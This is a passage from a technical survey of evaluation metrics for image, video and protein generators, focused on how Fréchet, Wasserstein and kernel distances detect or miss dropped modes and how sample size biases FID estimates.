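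| Rank levels of blur, of faint squares, and of face photographs mixed into the data | From 5,000 samples, MIND matched the kernel distance and FID did worse |

None of these experiments removed a mode. The last came closest, replacing between 1% and 10% of the ImageNet images with CelebA faces. This slightly lowered the share of every ImageNet class, but it mainly added a new kind of image. The task was also to rank the replacement levels, not to detect that something was missing.

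Berthet and colleagues also tested whether the metrics could be manipulated, and the results bear on mode collapse. They took 4,096 copies of a single image and altered each one imperceptibly so that the mean and covariance of their embeddings nearly matched those of real data. This reduced FID to 11.2% of its original value, the kernel distance to 12.2% and MIND to 31.1%. MIND fell least, but it still dropped by more than two-thirds even though the images would have looked identical to a viewer.

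The two-cluster example suggests how MIND would respond to a rare missing mode. With 2,048 coordinates, omitting B gives a population value of about 0.03 if B is 1% of the data and 0.0003 if it is 0.1%. With 5,000 samples on each side, chance differences between the two sample means alone add about 2.5 to the score, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If B is 1% of the data, even a calibrated test would detect its absence in only about one run in ten, although the reference set would contain about 50 examples of B, far more than the five needed to test a region chosen in advance. The figures for Inception features would differ because real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others.

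Unlike FID, MIND is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical. This is a property of the population value, so it doesn't guarantee that 5,000 samples are enough to detect a given difference. At the recommended sample size, MIND took less than a hundredth of FID's computing time and used less than a tenth of the memory.

### Distances restricted to the tail

Another way to strengthen the signal is to discard the bulk of the data before measuring. Gu and colleagues describe two versions. The first keeps only values above a threshold, computes the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated values that remain, and divides by the square of the threshold. The second, for data with many dimensions, keeps the points furthest from the origin, such as the top 10%, 5% or 1%, rescales each to length 1, and computes a sliced distance between the real and generated directions.

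The second version can greatly increase a rare mode's share of the sample if that mode lies far from the origin. In the 1,000-dimensional example, points in A are typically 31.6 from the origin and points in B 33.2. Although B makes up only 1% of the real data, it supplies nearly 40% of the most distant 1%. This increase depends on where the origin is. If the origin lay halfway between the clusters, A and B would be equally far from it and the selection would not favour B. The selection also leaves few examples to compare, since the top 1% of 10,000 is 100.

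### Why a critic's loss is not a measurement

A Wasserstein GAN trains its discriminator, called a critic, to find the function f in the second formula for W₁. The critic's loss is therefore often read as an estimate of W₁, but the estimate is accurate only if the critic finds nearly the best possible function. Stanczuk and colleagues tested a common version, WGAN-GP, on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, for which they could calculate W₁ exactly. The true value was 41.21, and after 300,000 updates the critic's estimate was about a tenth of that, even after they corrected for how steeply its output changed. In a two-dimensional example with eight clusters, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the corrected loss. A low loss can thus mean that the critic is weak, and a comparison of two GANs' losses is partly a comparison of their critics. When Stanczuk and colleagues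 trained WGAN-GP on faces, the loss did not fall even as the images improved.

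## What a Fréchet distance sees and what it misses

A Fréchet distance treats each distribution as a Gaussian. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians has an exact formula that uses only their means and covariances, so there is no need to search for a transport plan. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the name to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet, who studied a distance between probability laws that his friend Paul Lévy had proposed.

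If the real features have mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, and the generated features have mean μ_g and covariance Σ_g, the distance is

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^(1/2)).

The first term is the squared distance between the average real example and the average generated one. The second compares how the two sets vary around their averages. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. When the two covariances have the same principal axes, the second term is the sum over the axes of (s_r − s_g)², where s_r and s_g are the real and generated standard deviations along an axis.

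The covariance term also responds to correlations. Suppose two features each have variance 1 in both sets, but their correlation is +0.5 in the real set and −0.5 in the generated one. Each feature on its own matches perfectly, yet the Fréchet distance is 0.54.

Finite samples bias the estimate upwards, so the calculations below assume unlimited samples.

### FID and its relatives

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Its features are the 2,048 outputs of the last pooling layer of Inception-V3. Two distributions are equal only if the averages of all powers and products of their features agree, but for practical reasons the paper compares only means and covariances. It models the features as Gaussian because, of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy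 and so adds the fewest assumptions about everything else.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging CelebA photographs in six ways, and it rose with the level of damage each time. Five tests added noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or stray black and white pixels. The sixth replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the faces with ImageNet pictures. None removed one kind of face while leaving the rest intact, so these tests provide little evidence of how FID responds to mode dropping.

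Other fields use the same formula with a different network. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which usually takes its features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions. The Fréchet Audio Distance does the same for sound, and Protein FID compares protein structures using features from the protein model ESM3. All of them reduce the data to a mean and a covariance, so they share any weaknesses of that step.

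### The missing cluster

In the two-cluster example, omitting B moves the mean by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the mean term is 0.1² = 0.01. Along the line between the centres, the data have variance 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 1.99, while the generator has variance 1. The covariance term is therefore (√1.99 − 1)², or about 0.17. The data and generator have the same variance in all other directions, so the Fréchet distance is about 0.18. This value is the same in 2 or 2,048 dimensions, whereas the sliced Wasserstein distance shrinks as dimensions are added.

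| Share of B in the data | Mean term | Covariance term | Fréchet distance with B omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 16.8 | 41.8 |
| 10% | 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01% | 0.000001 | 0.000025 | 0.000026 |

Reducing B's share from 1% to 0.1% lowers the Fréchet distance by a factor of about 70. W₁ falls only by a factor of 10, in proportion to the lost probability.

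The distance falls steeply because the formula squares the differences in mean and standard deviation. If B has share p, the mean moves by 10p, which contributes 100p². The variance along the line rises above 1 by about 100p. For small p, this raises the standard deviation by about 50p, because the square root of 1 + x is roughly 1 + x/2, and contributes about 2,500p². The total is about 2,600p², so a mode ten times rarer should give a distance a hundred times smaller. The actual ratio is about 70 because the approximation is already too high at p = 1%.

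The response is close to quadratic when p is well below (s/D)², where s is the standard deviation within a cluster and D is the distance between the centres. Here that threshold is 1%. If the clusters were ten times tighter, with s = 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.01%. Omitting B would then give 0.82 at a share of 1% and 0.054 at 0.1%, a ratio of only 15. As with W₁, tight clusters make a missing mode easier to detect.

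The quadratic response is a particular problem when a generator loses many rare kinds at once. Suppose that 100 clusters, each with 0.01% of the data, lie 10 units from A in perpendicular directions. Omitting all of them removes 1% of the probability, as much as omitting B, but the Fréchet distance is only 0.0026.

Part of this weakness comes from the Gaussian approximation. The Fréchet distance never exceeds the true W₂² between the two distributions, and for rare modes it is far smaller. When B has 0.1% of the data, W₂² is about 0.045, roughly 18 times the Fréchet distance.

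Other faults affect the distance very differently. The next table uses 20 dimensions, with B at 1% of the data.

| Generator's output | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|
| B omitted | 0.18 |
| B at a tenth of its proper rate | 0.14 |
| B replaced by an invented cluster on the opposite side of A | 0.04 |
| Every sample shifted by 0.42 | 0.18 |
| The centre of A half the time, otherwise like the data | 1.8 |
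| Both clusters, with a tenth of the real spread | 15.6 |
| 1,000 stored training examples, repeated at random | about 0.14 |

A generator that omits B and adds a false cluster scores better than one that only omits B, because the false cluster restores the lost variance. A generator that memorises a thousand examples also scores well, because their mean and covariance are nearly right, although its W₁ is over 3.

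### Different distributions at a distance of zero

A Fréchet distance of zero shows only that the means and covariances agree. The single Gaussian fitted to the two-cluster data by maximum likelihood has the same mean and covariance as the data, so its Fréchet distance is zero even though it almost never produces B.

A completely collapsed generator can also reach zero. Along the line through A at 0 and B at 10, a generator that produces −1.31 half the time and 1.51 the other half has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1.99, the same as the data. In d dimensions, d + 1 different outputs are enough to match any mean and covariance. A generator with 21 possible outputs could therefore reach a distance of zero on the 20-dimensional version of the example. In the Inception embedding, 2,049 feature vectors would be enough, though images with exactly those features may not exist.

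Chen proves that for every distribution with some variation, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. If the original is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with that mean and covariance is an example. If the original is Gaussian, we can sample from a different distribution by starting at the mean and moving one standard deviation up or down each principal axis, choosing each direction with an independent coin flip.

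Chen also built a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features, but with two clusters. With 25,000 examples from each distribution, the FID between them was 2.00, compared with 1.99 between two sets of real features. Chen's own diagnostic, ZID, still distinguished the two distributions, rejecting equality in all 20 trials with only 2,000 examples from each.

Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still looked like noise, but their FID of 24.7 was better than the 58.6 for held-out real photographs. When Chen repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10, the noise images scored 31.1 and the real images 76.0.

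The comparison is slightly unfair to the real photographs. With 512 images, most of their score comes from chance differences between two small samples, and Chen fitted the noise images to the same reference set used to score them. With unlimited samples, the real photographs would score zero and no images could score lower. The experiment still shows that images with no recognisable content can come close to the required mean and covariance, so the problem is not confined to artificial feature vectors.

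The problem also remains with a different network. Chen fitted a Gaussian to reference features from DINO, a network trained without labels, and sampled feature vectors from that Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, the sampled vectors had a Fréchet distance of 33.9, compared with 76.5 for held-out real features, though they again had the advantage of coming from a Gaussian fitted to the reference.

### Too much variety or too little

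The formula squares differences in spread, so it gives the same value for opposite faults. In a direction where the real standard deviation is 1, a generator standard deviation of either 0.8 or 1.2 adds 0.04 to the distance. The first generator lacks variety, and the second produces examples that are too extreme.

The distinction matters for classifier-free guidance, a setting in diffusion models that pushes each image to match its class or prompt more closely. Strong guidance tends to give clean but similar images. Chen varied the guidance strength in DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet diffusion model, using 500 images from each of six classes. Averaged over the classes, FID was lowest at strength 2 and rose on both sides. At strength 1, the images were varied but often unrealistic. At strength 8, they could look realistic, but as little as 2.5% of the real images had a generated image nearby. The rise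 in FID alone does not show which fault is responsible.

ZID is designed to separate the two. It measures how similar examples are to one another within the real set and within the generated set, then compares both values with what random relabelling would give. If the generated examples are unusually alike and the real ones are not, ZID indicates too little variety. In all six classes, it indicated too much variety at strength 1 and too little at strengths 2, 4 and 8, so the setting with the best FID was already less varied than the data.

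FID can even rank the collapsed output as better. In a similar experiment with another model, SiT-XL/2, Chen found that one class had a lower FID at strength 16 than at strength 1 (107.2 against 125.8), although ZID indicated too little variety at 16.

### How the embedding decides which modes are visible

The two-cluster calculation assumes that the clusters are 10 apart in the embedding. If the network moves them closer together, the signal shrinks, so the choice of network determines which modes a Fréchet distance can detect.

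Inception-V3 was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes, none of them for people or faces. A single linear step separates the features FID uses from the network's class scores. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of generated face images affected FID most. These regions were often outside the face, on objects such as seat belts, bow ties and graduation caps.

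They then tested how far they could lower FID without changing the images themselves. In the first test, they recorded Inception's top class for each of 50,000 real images, then kept generated images only until each class had as many as it had among the real images. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. In the second test, they generated 250,000 images, searched for the sampling weights that gave the lowest FID, and drew 50,000 images with those weights. This lowered FID by 42% to 72%. On the face dataset FFHQ, it fell from 5.30 to 1.78.

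The selected images did not look clearly better, although gains of that size should be obvious. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also recomputed the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. With those features, the distance improved by only 4% to 11% in the second test.

Both tests changed only the proportions of different images in the sample, so much of the original FID must have come from wrong proportions. In that sense FID was responding to partial mode dropping, but the modes were largely ImageNet classes. An evaluator who wants to know whether a face generator omits elderly people needs features that separate faces by age. Matching the proportion of images with seat belts is no evidence that the generator includes elderly people.

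The same effect can change how models rank. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) compares two generators of celebrity faces, DDPM and StyleSwin, and judges StyleSwin's images better. DDPM still has the better FID, because Inception assigns its images to ImageNet classes in proportions closer to those of the real photographs.

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues looked for a network whose distances agree better with human judgement. More than 1,000 participants judged whether single images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers across 41 models and four datasets. Except on CIFAR-10, the Inception-based distance did not correlate strongly with how often people were fooled. It tended to rank GANs above diffusion models, although people usually found the diffusion images more realistic. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a larger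 network trained without labels, largely removed the disagreement.

Each participant judged one image at a time, so a metric's agreement with them is not evidence that it detects missing modes. Stein and colleagues therefore measured variety separately, within each ImageNet class. Strong guidance made DiT's images more convincing to people but much less varied. The DINOv2 distance became worse under strong guidance, as it should, but the model still scored very well. Stein and colleagues conclude that the distance gives more weight to realism than to diversity.

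The choice of network still matters when specialist networks are available. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks on small square tiles cut from microscope images of tissue. Between the same two halves of one collection, with 25,000 tiles in each half, the Fréchet distance ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the network. Much of that range reflects the scale of the features, since doubling every feature multiplies the distance by four.

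To remove the effect of scale, Bhat and colleagues divided each generator's distance by the distance between the two real halves. The result still depended on the network:

| Network | PixCell-256 | CytoSyn | Closer to the real tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 1.96 | 2.14 | PixCell-256 |
| Phikon-v2 | 2.97 | 2.89 | CytoSyn, narrowly |
| CONCH | 2.52 | 1.42 | CytoSyn |
| UNI2-h | 1.76 | 1.52 | CytoSyn |
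| Virchow2 | 1.65 | 1.49 | CytoSyn |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.59 | 1.44 | CytoSyn |

CytoSyn scores better than PixCell-256 with all five networks trained on tissue, but worse with Inception. The test gave PixCell-256 extra input to guide its output and CytoSyn none, so it doesn't establish which generator is better in general. The ratios also depend on the sample size, because the distance between two halves of the real data falls towards zero as the halves grow.

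Bhat and colleagues also constructed a difference that no tile-level distance could detect. They assembled two sets of artificial slides from the same pool of tiles. Each slide in one set contained a single type of tissue, while each slide in the other contained an equal mixture of two. The tile-level distance stayed at the level expected by chance. With CHIEF, a network that produces one feature vector for a whole slide, the distance was about 320 times as large. A second slide-level network showed no increase, possibly because it relies on the true position of each tile, which the artificial slides lacked.

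In video, the Fréchet distance (FVD) can similarly miss faults that appear over time. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) reports that FVD rises only slightly when a video's motion is badly distorted. It also reports that FVD fell drastically when videos were carefully selected from a large generated set with no motion at all. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) reports that FVD hardly responds to content that repeats unrealistically over time. The paper found this fault in one leading video model on every dataset tested.

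### Which directions carry the distance

A single number gives no indication of where two distributions differ, but the means and covariances behind it do. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from separate directions of the embedding. The least costly way to turn the real Gaussian into the generated one moves each point x to a point T(x). The contribution of a direction w, a vector of length 1, is the average squared movement along it:

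FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²].

The contributions from any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the full Fréchet distance. Lee and Kim choose the set that puts as much of the distance as possible in the first few directions.

In the two-cluster example, the first direction is the line between the centres, and it accounts for the whole distance of 0.18. About 6% of the distance comes from the shift in the mean and 94% from the loss of variance. An evaluator who sorted the real examples along this line would find those from B grouped at one end with no generated examples near them, which the total distance alone would not reveal.

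Lee and Kim applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, using captioned photographs from the COCO dataset as the reference. The FID was 14.6. The first of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of the distance, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%. To interpret the directions, Lee and Kim used CLIP to find real photographs at opposite ends of 24 concepts, such as bright versus dark, and checked which concepts best reproduced each direction.

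The first direction ran mainly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The generated images were shifted towards the simple end, and this shift in the mean accounted for 85% of the direction's contribution. Giving the model more denoising steps improved the images according to ImageReward, an automatic score meant to predict human preferences, but made FID worse. About two-thirds of the increase in FID lay along the first direction, because the images became even simpler.

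The second direction is more relevant to missing modes. The real and generated averages nearly coincided along it, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the real variance. This loss of nearly half the variance accounted for less than 4% of FID. Lee and Kim interpret it as a narrower range of lighting and of indoor and outdoor scenes, though this interpretation is less certain because the concepts reproduced the second direction much less closely than the first. An evaluator looking for dropped modes should compare the spread along each direction as well as that direction's contribution to FID.

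The protein results are stronger evidence that the total distance does not identify its cause. Lee and Kim generated 467 structures with the model La-Proteina and compared them with a reference set of natural proteins. Protein chains commonly fold into helices and sheets, but 58% of the generated structures contained no sheet. Yet the direction that separates helix-rich from sheet-rich proteins accounted for only 5.5% of Protein FID, while a single direction associated with overly regular structures accounted for 66%. Some of the excess of helices probably counts towards the second direction too, since the two overlap. Even so, a model could produce many more sheets and improve its score only slightly, or improve its score substantially while still producing very few.

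For video, Lee and Kim used the method to explain why FVD responds so weakly to flicker. They added motion blur to real clips, varying it from frame to frame, and compared the blurred clips with the originals. With I3D features, the main direction for changes in appearance accounted for 33% of the distance and the main direction for flicker accounted for 2%. With VideoMAE-v2, a network trained largely without labels, the shares were 6% for appearance and 47% for flicker.

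The decomposition can't detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged, because every direction then contributes zero. A fault in a rare mode may also rank low among the directions. In the Stable Diffusion comparison, a fault that accounts for 1% of the distance would rank below the third direction.

### Where FID does detect missing modes

When a large part of the distribution is missing, FID can be among the best tests. Chen removed 100 of the 200 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and ran eight metrics as permutation tests with 200 images in each sample. FID detected the loss in 94% of trials, the highest rate of the eight, and ZID detected it in 80%. FID also came first when Chen removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Removing whole classes changes the mean and covariance of the features, the two statistics that FID compares.

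FID also rises when samples lose variety broadly. StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN trained on faces, has a truncation setting, and lowering it trades variety for typical, clean images. Chen compared truncated and untruncated samples from the same model, using 5,000 of each. FID was 6.0 without truncation, 7.0 at a setting of 0.9, 22.1 at 0.7 and 57.9 at 0.5.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticize FID but defend it for similar uses. They consider large values a fairly reliable sign of failed training and find the metric dependable for following a single training run. They also think that improvements in FID from small changes to a model's settings usually correspond to better images. They see a danger in comparing models that differ greatly in architecture or training, because one may reproduce irrelevant ImageNet features better than the other. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* similarly recommends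 FVD mainly for comparing variants of one architecture.

The loss needed to raise a Fréchet distance noticeably also depends on how many classes the data contain. Suppose there are K equally common classes, with centres at distance R from a common origin in perpendicular directions. Omitting m of them gives a mean term of R²m/(K(K − m)). Omitting two classes of ten gives 0.025R², but omitting 200 of 1,000 gives only 0.00025R², although each is a fifth of the data. Omitting a single class gives 0.011R² when there are ten classes and 0.000001R² when there are 1,000. The smaller mean term with many classes may help explain why Bischoff and colleagues found no clear rise in FID once their samples included at least 800 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

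## How Fréchet distances change with sample size

FID evaluations usually compare 50,000 samples in 2,048 dimensions. If the features were Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, a perfect generator would get an average Fréchet distance of about 21, although the true distance is 0. Omitting B raises the true distance by only 0.18 if B holds 1% of the data, and by 0.0025 if it holds 0.1%. An evaluator's ability to detect the loss depends more on how much the bias varies between repeated evaluations than on how large it is.

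### Why the estimate is too high

Suppose that real and generated features both follow the Gaussian N(0, I) in d dimensions. The evaluator knows the mean and covariance of the real features exactly but estimates those of the generated features from n samples. Errors in the sample mean make the mean term of the distance equal d/n on average, instead of 0.

The covariance term adds far more. Write the sample covariance as I + H, where the matrix H holds the sampling errors. If H has an eigenvalue h, the generator appears to have a standard deviation of √(1 + h) along that axis, where the true value is 1. The axis then adds (√(1 + h) − 1)² to the distance, or about h²/4. Over all the axes, this comes to a quarter of the sum of the squared entries of H. The d diagonal entries have variance 2/n and the d(d − 1) others have variance 1/n, so the squares add up to d(d + 1)/n on average. The total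 bias is approximately

d/n + d(d + 1)/(4n).

For d = 2,048 and n = 50,000, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 20.98. A covariance matrix of this size has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the error in each adds about 0.00001 to the second term. The errors are squared, so positive and negative ones can't cancel.

The approximation requires n to be well above d. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Chen who wrote *What FID Hides*) ran a simulation that can be used to check it in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*. They used Gaussians with d = 5,000, n = 100,000 and a true distance of 5. The same calculation, carried one term further, predicts an average estimate of 37.9, and their 50 trials averaged 37.86.

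Real embeddings give a much smaller bias, partly because their variance sits in fewer directions. Chen and colleagues show that when the generator matches the data, an error in the covariance between two directions with variances a and b has a weight of ab/(a + b). The weight is 1/2 if both variances are 1, but about 0.01 if one is 1 and the other is 0.01. Suppose 100 of the 2,048 directions have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.01. The bias at n = 50,000 then falls from 21 to about 0.28.

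Fréchet distances also depend on the overall scale of the features. For seven ImageNet generators, Chen and colleagues found that the usual FID from 50,000 images was about 0.63 above their best estimate of the true value. With 10,000 images the excess was 3.59, so it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images.

### The missing cluster against the noise

The bias does not affect a test calibrated on real samples of the same size, so the remaining obstacle is random variation between samples. In the unit-variance case, each distinct covariance entry adds 1/(2n) to the distance on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7/n. These contributions vary almost independently, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of entries. It is roughly d/(2n), or 0.02 at n = 50,000, which is about a thousandth of the bias.

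| | B is 1% | B is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| True distance with B omitted | 0.18 | 0.0025 |
| Bias at 50,000 samples | 21 | 21 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Power of a calibrated test at the 5% level | nearly 100% | about 6% |
| Samples needed for 90% power | about 18,000 | about 1.2 million |

The test easily detects the loss of B when B makes up 1% of the real data, even though the signal is less than a hundredth of the bias. At 0.1%, its rejection rate is barely above its false alarm rate. However, 50,000 real samples would contain about 50 examples of B, and an evaluator who knew to look for B could detect the loss by counting with only about 9,200 real and 9,200 generated samples. The samples contain enough evidence, but the Fréchet distance mixes it with noise from two million unrelated covariance entries.

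These figures assume a known reference, nearly Gaussian features and equal variance in every direction within the clusters. If the reference is itself a sample of 50,000, the bias and the scatter both roughly double, to 42 and 0.04, but the loss of B at 1% is still easy to detect.

The assumption of equal variance matters more. With only 100 directions of variance 1, as in the earlier example, the scatter falls to about 0.001. If the line between the clusters is one of those directions, the calibrated test would detect the loss of B about three times in four, even at 0.1%. A rare mode is therefore easier to detect in an embedding with little unrelated variance.

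### When the bias reverses a ranking

Using the same number of samples for every generator does not give their FIDs the same bias, because a generator with less variety also has smaller sampling errors. Evaluators often assume the biases are equal and compare FIDs without calibrating them. Suppose a generator has the right mean, but its standard deviation is too small by a fraction s in every direction. Its true distance is d·s², while its bias is about (1 − s) times that of a perfect generator. For small s, the reduction in bias is larger than the true distance.

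With 50,000 samples in 2,048 dimensions, any generator whose spread is up to about 1% too small gets a better average score than a perfect one. With 10,000 samples, the limit rises to about 5%. At that sample size, a generator whose spread is 2.5% too small scores about 1.4 lower (better) than a perfect one, while the scatter is only about 0.1, so it would score better in practically every comparison. Uncorrected FID therefore gives better scores to generators with mild intra-mode collapse, and this effect grows as the sample shrinks.

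*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) gives a 2,048-dimensional example in which FID estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order. The paper also proves that no estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution. If a distribution mixes two components in proportions w and 1 − w, the average of any estimator based on n samples is a polynomial in w, but the true distance generally is not, because its formula contains a square root. A polynomial can still approximate such a function very closely, so the result does not rule out an estimator with negligible bias.

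Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, looked for the same effect in trained image generators. They plotted FID against 1/N, where N is the number of generated images, and found nearly straight lines whose slopes differed between models. Many of these models generated different kinds of image, so different slopes were to be expected. A comparison of two separately trained DCGANs with the same architecture is stronger evidence. Which of the two had the lower FID depended on the sample size.

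Over 50 runs with 50,000 images each, the FID of one DCGAN averaged 14.61 with a standard deviation of only 0.058. This scatter is too small to explain the bias, so repeating an evaluation at the same sample size would give almost the same biased score each time.

Chong and Forsyth conclude that nobody should compare generators by FID at a fixed sample size. Later results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this is too strict for good generators of the same data. Across their seven ImageNet models, the upward bias in FID at 50,000 images averaged 0.629, with a standard deviation of only 0.027. Variation that small could reverse a gap of a few hundredths between two models, but is unlikely to reverse one of 0.2. The models also ranked in the same order by corrected and published FID at each of the three image resolutions. The correction had a larger effect on the values themselves, lowering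 one model's FID from a published 0.97 to 0.33.

### Extrapolating to unlimited samples

Because the bias is nearly proportional to 1/N, an evaluator can estimate it from the way FID changes with N. The extrapolated FID of Chong and Forsyth, written FID∞, works as follows:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their features.
2. Compute FID at 15 sample sizes between 5,000 and 50,000, reshuffling the images each time.
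3. Fit a straight line to the scores as a function of 1/N.
4. Read off the line's value at 1/N = 0, which corresponds to unlimited samples.

Nobody can compute the true value for a trained generator, so Chong and Forsyth tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000. The predictions were close to the values they computed directly. Chong and Forsyth also reduced the scatter by spacing the generator's random inputs more evenly. For BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, this lowered the standard deviation of the ordinary FID from 0.056 to 0.042.

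The straight line is only an approximation, since the bias also has terms in 1/N², 1/N³ and so on. Chen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the method that splits N samples into groups of N/3 and 2N/3. Doubling the larger group's score and subtracting the smaller group's cancels the 1/N term exactly. In the unit-variance example with N = 75,000, a perfect generator scores 21.13 on 50,000 samples and 42.49 on 25,000, so the combined estimate is 2 × 21.13 − 42.49, or about −0.2. This is much closer to the true distance of 0, but the error is still larger than the 0.18 caused by omitting B, and a real distance cannot be negative.

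The approximation breaks down when there are fewer samples than features. As Berthet and colleagues note, the sample covariance then cannot have full rank, so the generator appears to have no variance in some directions. This often happens when evaluators compute a separate score for each small group of patients. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) tested extrapolation from 150 images with 2,048 features and found that it closed only 36% of the gap between the score on those images and the score on the group's full sample. Near the sample sizes of interest, the score changed with 1/N about three times as steeply as the fitted line.

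The medical test also showed that the reference set contributes to the bias. The score was about 1.5 times as sensitive to the number of real images as to the number of generated ones, so generating more images would have left much of the bias in place.

### How many samples an accurate estimate needs

Chen and colleagues work out how many samples different estimators need, assuming Gaussian features, a known reference, a variance of at most 1 in any direction and means at most 1 apart. The table gives their results, with e as the permitted error. The last column omits constant factors, so evaluators can use it to compare the methods but not to decide how many samples to draw.

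| Estimator | Error with n samples | Samples for d = 2,048 and e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | √(d/n) + d²/n | 42 million |
| FID∞ | √(d/n) + d³/n² | 500,000 |
| Second-order extrapolation | √(d/n) + d⁴/n³ | 260,000 |
| Relative Taylor Debiasing | √(d/n) | 200,000 |

In each error, the shared term √(d/n) is scatter and the second part is bias. At n = 50,000 the scatter term is about 0.2, ten times the scatter calculated above, because it also applies to generators far from the data. The largest part of the scatter disappears when the generator nearly matches the data.

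Second-order extrapolation fits a curve with 1/n and 1/n² terms, which cancels both of those parts of the bias. Higher orders cancel more terms but amplify the scatter. Chen and colleagues also give more weight to scores from larger subsamples, which are less noisy. This weighting lowered the typical error, averaged over three orders of extrapolation, by 17% to 26%, depending on the embedding.

Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD) removes the cause of the bias. Suppose an evaluator wants the square of an unknown mean. Squaring the sample mean gives too high a value on average, because the sampling error multiplies itself. If the evaluator instead multiplies the means of two separate halves of the sample, the errors are independent and their product averages zero. RTD applies this idea to the covariance in four steps:

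1. Use a pilot group of samples to get a rough estimate of the generator's covariance.
2. Expand the Fréchet distance as a series in the difference between the true covariance and the rough one. The term of order k multiplies k copies of this difference.
3. Estimate each copy from a separate group of the remaining samples, so that no error multiplies itself.
4. Add the terms up to an order that grows with the logarithm of d/e, and ignore the rest.

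RTD needs on the order of d/e² samples, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses two generators whose variances differ by only 4e/d in every direction, or 0.0002 for d = 2,048 and e = 0.1. This difference is hard to detect from samples, but over all d directions it changes the Fréchet distance by more than 2e. Any method accurate to within e must therefore tell the two generators apart, which takes at least d/(128e²) samples.

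For the ImageNet experiments, Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images from each of the seven models. They used 300,000 to estimate the true distance with RTD and divided the rest into five test sets of 50,000. The table shows the average error of each method.

| Features and sample size | Plug-in | FID∞ | Second-order extrapolation | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.6 |
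| Inception, 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| DINOv2, 50,000 | 6.94 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| CLIP, 50,000 | 0.23 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.055 |

Using RTD to set the target could have favoured RTD, but RTD also had the lowest error on Inception features when the target came from FID∞ or the plug-in estimator. RTD probably failed with 10,000 images because the pilot group was too small for 2,048 features, which makes the later terms of the series unstable. Second-order extrapolation was more robust, and with 10,000 images it was about as accurate on Inception features as FID∞ was with 50,000.

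### What debiasing cannot repair

Even a perfect estimate would only recover the population distance, which can be 0 for a generator that lacks many modes.

Debiasing can also make a missing mode harder to detect, because the corrected estimates vary more. In the simulation with a true distance of 5, the plug-in estimates averaged 37.86 with a standard deviation of 0.014, while the RTD estimates averaged 4.90 with a standard deviation of 0.116. RTD is therefore better for estimating the distance, but a calibrated test under these conditions would detect much smaller changes with the plug-in estimate.

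FID∞ and RTD both treat the reference mean and covariance as exact, so neither corrects errors in them. In the unit-variance case with a reference sample of 50,000 examples, a perfect generator would still score about 21 after unlimited sampling, because the reference differs by chance from the distribution it came from. A generator that repeated those 50,000 examples at random would score 0 after unlimited sampling. If the reference set is also the training set, removing the generator's sampling bias therefore leaves a score that favours memorisation.

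## Kernel distances and classifier tests

Kernel distances avoid the bias of FID by comparing examples in pairs. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two examples are, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three average similarities:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are independent real examples, and y and y′ are independent generated ones. If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

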